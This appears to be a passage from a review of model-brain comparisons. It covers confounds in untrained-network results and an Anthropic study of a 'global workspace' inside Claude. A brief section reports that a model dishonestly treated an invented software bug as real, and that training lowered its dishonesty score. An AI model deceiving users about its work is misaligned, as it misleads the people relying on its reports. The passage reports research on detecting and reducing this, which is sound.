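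This explanation of most of the original result is convincing, but it comes from a single-author preprint in which 24 of 88 advance predictions failed. In the three-person data, the untrained network still leads by 0.023 under another common distance measure, and nobody has explained why. The explanation also doesn't undermine Kazemian and colleagues' results with untrained convolutional networks, because they used fitted mappings.

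Neither network predicted V1 much better than simple image measurements did. In the three-person data, each picture's average brightness alone had an RSA score of 0.054, as good as the untrained network's. Maps of brightness and contrast had higher encoding scores than every version of the small network in both datasets. In the eight-person data, with responses pooled to a four-by-four grid, these maps scored 0.417, the trained network 0.395 and the untrained one 0.342. A higher area that responds to objects is a better place to look for effects of learning, because training helped there and both networks were more useful than brightness and contrast.

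### Untrained language models

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, had found something similar in language. They compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people who read or heard sentences and stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to predict the recordings better too. But transformers with random weights also predicted the recordings surprisingly well, and architectures that scored well before training tended to score well after it. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that architecture contributes substantially to the match.

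Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the recordings from that study, mainly fMRI data from people reading short passages. They first questioned how researchers had divided the data. Researchers commonly choose the test sentences at random and fit the mapping to the rest, so the sentences next to a test sentence are often among those used for fitting.

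Suppose, for example, that a person reads three passages of four sentences each. The signal in one voxel depends only on how alert the person is, which changes so slowly that the signal is the same for all four sentences of a passage. The "model" consists only of labels that identify the passage and contain no information about language.

| Passage | Signal | Prediction with one sentence per passage held out | Prediction with the whole passage held out |
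|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Glaciers | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Opera | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |

When the test contains one sentence from each passage, the fit includes the other three and predicts the signal perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1. If a whole passage is held out instead, its label is missing from the fitting data, so the best available guess is the average of the other two passages. $R^2$ then falls to −1.25, which is worse than always guessing the overall average.

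A language model's activity can serve as a label of this kind, because sentences about bees share words and context. With random splits, Feghhi and colleagues found that a trivial feature that encoded only how close together sentences were in time predicted the brain recordings better than the language models did, and accounted for most of what the models had explained. They therefore kept neighbouring sentences on the same side of the split in the rest of their analysis.

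Pictures can cause the same problem if the brain's signal drifts during a scan. When Leutenegger kept all the pictures from a scanner run on the same side of the split, one person's encoding scores fell by about 0.05. This was a large drop, since the scores were mostly around 0.1 or lower, although the fits also used slightly fewer pictures. The trained network scored higher than the untrained one with either split.

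### Sentence length and position

Even with better splits, untrained language models predicted some brain activity. Feghhi and colleagues showed that the models explained nothing beyond two simple features, the length of a sentence and its position in the passage. An untrained transformer can provide this information because its position codes let the activity at the last word depend on how many words came before. Brain activity may also vary with these features, since longer sentences give the brain more to process and its responses may change as a passage goes on.

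So the architecture did produce the untrained score in a narrow sense, because the position codes are part of the design. But counting words would have produced it too, so the result gives no reason to think that attention makes a network process language as the brain does.

Trained models did better, though again mostly for simple reasons. Once Feghhi and colleagues had replaced pronouns with the nouns they stood for, length, position and a fixed embedding for each word accounted for most of the trained models' score on the passages. Information about a word's sense in context and about sentence structure added only a little. A high score on these data is therefore weak evidence that a model combines words as people do. The brain may still use sentence structure, because fMRI is slow and may miss much of what happens within a sentence.

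*Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains Emerge From Fragile Methods and Overlooked Confounds* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2025) extended the criticism to more recordings and methods. Again, simple variables such as position and word rate could account for what untrained models predicted, and they performed well even compared with trained models.

### How the match changes during training

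If position and length fully explained the match between language models and brains, the match wouldn't improve as models learned more about language. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed models of eight sizes through 34 stages of training, up to 300 billion tokens. They tested the models on several sets of brain recordings, with stricter checks than earlier studies used.

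The models' match with the brain's language regions improved early in training and then levelled off. It followed their formal competence (knowledge of grammar and other linguistic rules) more closely than their functional competence (which includes world knowledge and reasoning). Functional competence kept improving after the match levelled off. AlKhamissi and colleagues take this to mean that the language regions mainly represent the form of language, while other parts of the brain do more of the reasoning.

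This is better evidence for an effect of training than a single comparison of trained and untrained models, because sentence length stays the same at every stage. But it is still a correlation between two curves that both rise early and then flatten, and other abilities may follow the same course. The study also found that larger models didn't reliably match the brain better when every model contributed the same number of features to the mapping. The small advantage of larger DINOv3 models might shrink under the same control.

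AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that untrained models matched the brain better when they combined information from several words than when they used only the last word. This held for transformers, recurrent networks and simple averages of the words. Averaging doesn't use attention, so the advantage isn't specific to transformers. It may partly be another effect of position and length, which any running combination of words can reflect.

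### Whether prediction shows a shared mechanism

Better splits and controls make it clearer what a network predicts, but they don't show how the network or the brain computes it. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that good predictions on collections of natural images are weak evidence about mechanism, because many properties of such images occur together. A network can therefore predict brain activity from one property while the brain responds to another.

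Suppose a brain area responds to the shape of animals, and a unit in a network responds to fur. A test set contains 50 animals, 48 of them furry, and 50 vehicles, two of them with visible fur seats or covers. The correlation between the two responses is 0.92, so the network looks like an excellent model of the area. If the test set had equal numbers of furry animals, hairless animals, fur-covered vehicles and ordinary vehicles, the correlation would be 0.

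Bowers and colleagues therefore want researchers to test networks the way psychologists test people, by changing one property at a time and checking whether networks and people respond the same way. They review many experiments in which networks failed such tests. For instance, image classifiers often relied on texture where people relied on shape.

The way networks represent features can make the problem worse. *Representation Biases* describes how networks represent some features more strongly than others, depending on how simple or common the features are, and warns that this can distort comparisons with brains.

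Defenders reply that researchers should improve the comparison rather than give up on prediction. Thobani and colleagues propose mapping networks to brains only in ways that also work between one brain and another. They report that, in recordings from mice and people, such mappings predicted activity accurately and also kept different brain areas apart. They conclude that predicting the brain well doesn't inherently conflict with identifying its mechanism. They also insist on testing predictions in both directions, from network to brain and from brain to network. In the example, a network that represented both fur and shape could predict a brain area that represents only shape, but on a balanced set of pictures the brain area couldn't predict the fur units.

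This answers the complaint that linear mappings are too flexible better than it answers Bowers's main objection. Shape and fur predict each other well on the original pictures, so telling them apart requires different pictures, not a stricter mapping.

Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) make another reply in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*. One network's reliance on texture counts against that network, and researchers can build another with a different architecture, objective or set of images. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it gives no reason to think any particular high-scoring network shares a mechanism with the brain.

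The two sides could agree on tests with stimuli for which rival explanations predict different results. Researchers could use pictures matched for brightness and contrast, or sentences of equal length in random order with no surrounding passage. If an untrained network still predicted the brain's responses, that would be much better evidence that its architecture matters. Researchers could then change one part of the architecture at a time, such as pooling or attention, to find out which was responsible.

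## A global workspace in a language model

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, started from a theory of how the brain shares information between its parts and looked for something in Claude that does the same job. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found it, although nobody had designed it. Like the study of gates in a small transformer, this study compares a network with a theory of the brain and includes no brain recordings. Studies that predict brain recordings instead compare a network with the brain one pattern of activity at a time.

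### The theory and its built-in versions

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. They share a workspace that can hold very little information at once. The brain broadcasts whatever enters the workspace to all the processors, so any of them can use it. For example, a driver on a familiar road steers without much thought. If a passenger mentions that the bridge ahead is closed, the driver can use that one fact to pick another route, answer the passenger and work out a new arrival time.

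Baars meant this as a theory of consciousness, but the comparison with Claude concerns only which information a system can report and use flexibly.

Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache later proposed how neurons could implement the workspace. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on the Anthropic paper, describes a network of neurons with long fibres that is densest in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. Its best-known signature is ignition. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, activity either amplifies itself and spreads widely or dies away. A stimulus at the threshold can have either result, with little in between. A second signature is limited capacity, which is why people who are concentrating on one thing can completely miss another.

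Some artificial networks have a workspace by design. In the shared-workspace networks of Anirudh Goyal and colleagues, specialised modules compete to write to a small common memory, and all the modules then receive its contents. The architecture provides the bottleneck and the broadcast, and training determines what the modules write. This is much like PBWM, where the designers supplied the gates and the network learned when to open them. A standard transformer has neither separate modules nor a bottleneck of this kind.

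### The Jacobian lens

Since people can usually put the contents of their workspace into words, Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a language model could put into words. A small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the stream at the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. The team averaged it over positions and over 1,000 samples of text:

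$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\geq t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. To read the activity at a layer, one applies the matrix and then the model's usual output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

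"Norm" rescales a final-layer vector, and the matrix $W_U$ then turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of the words that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later.

Averaging matters because activity can affect a word's score for reasons specific to one text. Suppose one direction in the stream raises the score of *France* by 1 in each of ten texts, while another raises it by 3 in one text and has no effect in the other nine. The averages are 1 and 0.3, so the lens links *France* mainly with the first direction.

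Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. The J-space consists of all the activity patterns that one can build by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Without this limit, the J-space could include every activity pattern, because there are more tokens than dimensions in the stream. For example, in a plane with the three vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), combinations of two vectors reach every point, but single vectors reach only three rays. With a limit of one vector, the closest point in the J-space to the activity (1, 3) is (0, 3). That point is the activity's J-space component, and the remaining (1, 0) is not part of it.

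In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the team studied most, the J-space component accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in activity, beyond what random directions would explain. The median number of active J-lens vectors was about 25. The lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers and the next word in the last few. The possible workspace lies between these two groups of layers, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack workspace content or the lens fails to read it.

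### Report and deliberate control

To test whether the model could report what it was thinking of, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", *soccer* ranked high in the J-lens. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the J-lens vectors for soccer and rugby in the model's activity, it answered "Rugby".

This result is largely expected because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The team therefore also took the model's full representation of a concept, measured without the lens, and split it into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. With equally large changes, swapping this component put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder. The difference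 is large, but the way the directions were chosen still favours the J-space.

To test deliberate control, the team asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. The model copied the sentence normally, and partway through the word "crookedly" the top word in the lens was *orange*. When the team asked it to work out 3² − 2, *nine* appeared in the middle layers and *seven* in later ones.

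Mentioning a concept put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to think about it. The better evidence that the model can control what enters the J-space is that concepts appeared there much less often when the prompt called them irrelevant. Telling the model not to think of something did little to keep it out, and people have the same trouble when they try not to think of a white bear.

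Another experiment separated imagining a property from detecting it. The model read JavaScript code and was told to imagine that it was Python. The word *Python* rose in the lens's list, but the activity outside the J-space that normally distinguishes the two languages hardly changed. When the model read a real past-tense sentence, the activity that signals tense changed strongly, but the word *past* stayed far down the list. A model can therefore use a property of a text without representing its name in the J-space.

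### Hidden steps in reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider without naming it. The lens showed *spider* in the middle layers, and swapping it for *ant* changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word on 70 per cent of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

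This is stronger evidence than the test of report, because the lens selects the spider direction for its effect on the word "spider", while the answer here is a number. The direction might still contain a trace of the answer, 8, so the team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the hidden concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

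The team repeated the comparison between the J-space and the rest of the activity on 90 questions. The J-space component of the hidden concept accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 per cent of trials, and this fell to 6 per cent when the team prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

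Global workspace theory also requires that many processes can use the same content. The team tested this by replacing the vector for *France* with the one for *China* while the model answered questions about a country's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed all three answers correctly. The full test also covered months, animals and numbers, and the evidence for broadcast was good for countries but patchy elsewhere. Overall, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 with the strength of the swap doubled. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases and swaps between numbers in none. The number swaps may have failed because the vectors for number words don't match the way the model represents small numbers, or because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space.

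Results were better for numbers that were intermediate steps in a longer calculation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing the 21 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing the 42 with 63 made 70 more likely, which is 63 + 7. Later layers therefore operated on the number according to its place in the calculation. Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently took place outside the J-space.

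### Spanish text and French answers

In the theory, routine processing doesn't need the workspace. To test this, the team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language and swapped the name of that language for another in the J-space. With $V$ holding the two J-lens vectors as columns, the swap is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Multiplying the activity $h$ by the pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives $c$, the amount of each vector in $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. Suppose the vector for *Spanish* is (1, 0, 0), the vector for *French* is (0, 1, 0), and the activity is (3, 0.5, 6). Then $c$ is (3, 0.5), and the new activity is (0.5, 3, 6). The third entry, which represents everything else in the stream, including any information about Spanish grammar, stays the same.

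The table gives the results for a Spanish passage.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway | Yes | Yes |

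For the last task, the team had inserted a French sentence into the passage. The model still detected it, although the J-space now represented the surrounding text as French too. Results were similar across eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, but the model used it only to answer questions about the language.

The swap changed activity only at the question's tokens. The passage's tokens kept their original activity, so attention could still retrieve Spanish words, and perhaps the label *Spanish*, from them. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need the label at the question's tokens to continue the text, but the model might still use the label elsewhere.

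A second experiment used line length. Claude tracks how many characters a line contains because this helps it predict where the line will break. When the model was only continuing a text, numbers almost never appeared in the lens, yet the lines broke in about the right place. When the team asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When the team asked for the first letter of the count, the same swap changed the answer from F to S. The swap had no effect on the line breaks. That is weak evidence by itself, and less informative than the absence of numbers, because the J-space contained hardly any numbers to swap while the model was continuing a text.

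### Removing the J-space

The team also removed most of the J-space's contents at once. At each position, they deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy fell most on questions with a hidden step, which the model normally answered almost perfectly. When the deletions covered the widest range of layers, it fell to nearly zero. Most next-word predictions in ordinary text changed much less.

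On a set of fourteen tasks, even the strongest version had little effect on answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, finding the odd one out, checking grammar or picking an answer out of a passage. But it reduced Sonnet 4.5 to well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5 on translating, summarizing, completing analogies, answering trivia questions, solving simple ciphers and writing sonnets. Performance on arithmetic problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own output.

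Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. The results also fit a simpler division between tasks where the model chose from given options or copied from a text, which it still did well, and tasks where it had to produce the answer itself, where performance fell most. The model did badly on trivia questions, which need little reasoning, but still did well on multiple-choice questions that also test knowledge. Giving the same questions in both formats would help distinguish between the two explanations.

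The result of an experiment that Dehaene and Naccache had suggested is harder to explain by the format of the answer. The model read a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was told to name either that country or a different one. With *France* deleted from the early workspace layers, the model could still name France when asked to. But when it was supposed to name a different country, it answered France about five times as often as before the deletion. The early representation therefore seems to help suppress the obvious answer. In people, this kind of control depends partly on the prefrontal cortex.

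### How it differs from the brain's workspace

Several of the twenty-five active words often describe one idea, so their number is not directly comparable to the three or four items that people can hold in working memory. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any point across all the workspace layers, and only one or two at a single layer. When the model read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the J-space after it had read the first few, including ones it had not yet reached, apparently because the J-space was representing the category. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared from the J-space within a few words. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the J-space holds something like a single context, with many words describing it.

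The contents of the J-space also compete to some extent. The model could hold two concepts at the same position, but a concept and the answer to a sum rarely appeared together. When the model also had to hold a concept, the answer to the sum ranked near the top of the lens in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent. This interference is milder than what people experience when they do two demanding things at once. The limit also matters less for a transformer, because it can use attention to retrieve whatever was in the J-space at earlier positions.

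Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that nobody had yet demonstrated ignition in the model. They proposed presenting a stimulus at different strengths to see whether the J-space switches on suddenly. The Anthropic team then added an experiment that mixed the input vectors of two countries:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, activity in the early layers moved gradually from country B to country A. In layers from about the start of the workspace range onward, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. With the most ambiguous mixtures, the J-space settled on one country in most sentences by about halfway through the model.

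This resembles the all-or-none part of ignition. But activity outside the J-space made the same jump slightly later, so the jump isn't specific to the workspace. The experiment also varied which country the input resembled, whereas the proposal was to vary the strength of the stimulus.

In the brain, ignition also depends on recurrence, in which loops between regions amplify activity and keep it going. A transformer has no such loops. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can imitate a recurrent network for as many steps as there are layers, and that the model can extend its processing by writing words and reading them back. These mechanisms may serve the same purpose as the brain's loops, but the causal steps are different.

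The brain theory also predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long fibres. The J-space instead consists of directions in the same stream that carries everything else, with no units of its own. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain to have specialised cells because of its physical constraints, but they mention recent recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex that suggest overlapping codes there too. If the brain uses such codes for its workspace, this difference would shrink.

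The resemblance is therefore mostly functional. The swaps show what the J-space's contents do in Claude, which gives the resemblance a causal basis that an encoding score lacks. But in global workspace theory, the brain achieves the same thing through different mechanisms.

### What post-training changes

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, and post-training teaches it to behave as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with its post-trained version. Both have the same architecture, so any difference between them came from post-training.

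Both the base model and the post-trained model had a working J-space, so post-training isn't needed to produce one. Post-training changed whose point of view the J-space represented. In one prompt, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and no longer feeling pain. While processing that sentence, the post-trained model had *unsafe*, *dangerous* and *WARNING* in its J-space, and the base model had *pain*, *now* and *feels*. The same difference appeared with small sets of prompts about bereavement, other dangers and answers the model was supposed to withhold. Both models gave similar replies, but the base model usually had the relevant words in its J-space only once the reply had begun.

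The post-trained model also showed possible signs of monitoring itself. When the team told it not to think about something while copying a sentence, the forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the J-space. Words beginning with "fail" then appeared on 93 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent in the base model. Dehaene and Naccache see this as an early form of human error monitoring. The team is more cautious, because the instruction itself could have brought up these words even if the model did not register that it had failed.

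In another experiment, the team deliberately changed the J-space through training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which discussed principles such as honesty. Afterwards, words like *ethical* and *honestly* appeared in its J-space even during uninterrupted tasks, and the model was dishonest less often. On a test in which an earlier step had invented a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the team deleted the new words from the J-space, the score rose to 0.22.

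### Whether training produced the workspace

Dehaene and Naccache point out that the initial architecture had no division between modules and a workspace, and that training did not explicitly promote one. They conclude that the workspace emerged because it is useful for flexible planning, and that it may be a general solution that brains and machines both converge on. Gurnee and colleagues likewise write that next-word prediction alone is enough to produce a workspace.

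Training must have produced the contents of the J-space. In a network with random weights, a question about an animal that spins webs could activate *spider* only by accident. It is less clear how much of the J-space's organisation came from training. The paper includes no untrained network, no model from early in pretraining and no architecture other than the transformer. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know when in pretraining the workspace appears, whether it appears gradually, or how it depends on model size. The base model shows only that next-word prediction is enough to produce the workspace in this architecture.

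The architecture provides much of what Baars's theory requires, since the residual stream and attention make information available to later layers and positions. A transformer therefore doesn't have to learn to connect isolated processors, which is the workspace's main purpose in the theory. But the stream makes all its contents available, including the 90 per cent or more outside the J-space. The transformer seems to have learned to use a small part of the stream for content that many different operations can draw on.

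Some of the structural evidence may also result from the method. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next feedforward layer amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and they took this as a sign of broadcast. But the lens finds directions by tracing effects on words back through those same layers, so it will tend to favour directions that the layers amplify. Measuring the amplification in an untrained network would give a baseline. The switch to next-word prediction in the last layers is also partly automatic, because little processing remains between those layers and the output.

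Evidence from attention heads is less open to this objection because it includes an effect on behaviour. The team identified the 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers that best copied J-lens vectors from one position to another. When the team inserted a concept into the model's activity, the model reported it on 54 per cent of trials, but on only 9 per cent with these heads disabled. Disabling random heads in the same layers didn't reduce its reports. Since all the heads have the same design, training must have given these their special role.

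The form of the training target may explain why the workspace consists of words. A language model can act only by producing tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that keeping intermediate results in a format close to the output is convenient. The choice of target also shaped the code in the navigation networks. Gurnee and colleagues predict that a model able to produce images could develop a visual part of its workspace. But the lens can find only what corresponds to words in the vocabulary, so testing this prediction would require a different lens.

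Anthropic also invited two more commentaries and published them with Dehaene and Naccache's in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, wrote one. Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on how language models work internally, wrote the other. His includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. This makes it less likely that those findings are peculiar to Claude. But if the open model is also a transformer trained on text, as most are, the replication can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training.

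Researchers could make the missing comparisons with open models, using the code that the Anthropic team has released. They could apply the lens to saved versions of one model, from random weights to the end of pretraining, and repeat the swaps at each stage. If the J-space began to carry hidden steps only when the model learned to answer questions that need them, that would support the idea that it emerges because it is useful. Researchers could also train a recurrent language model on the same text, which would help to explain the N-back errors. Because its state has a fixed size, it might develop a tighter bottleneck than a transformer does. If it answered the questions equally well but developed no comparable workspace, that would suggest that the workspace depends more on the transformer's design.
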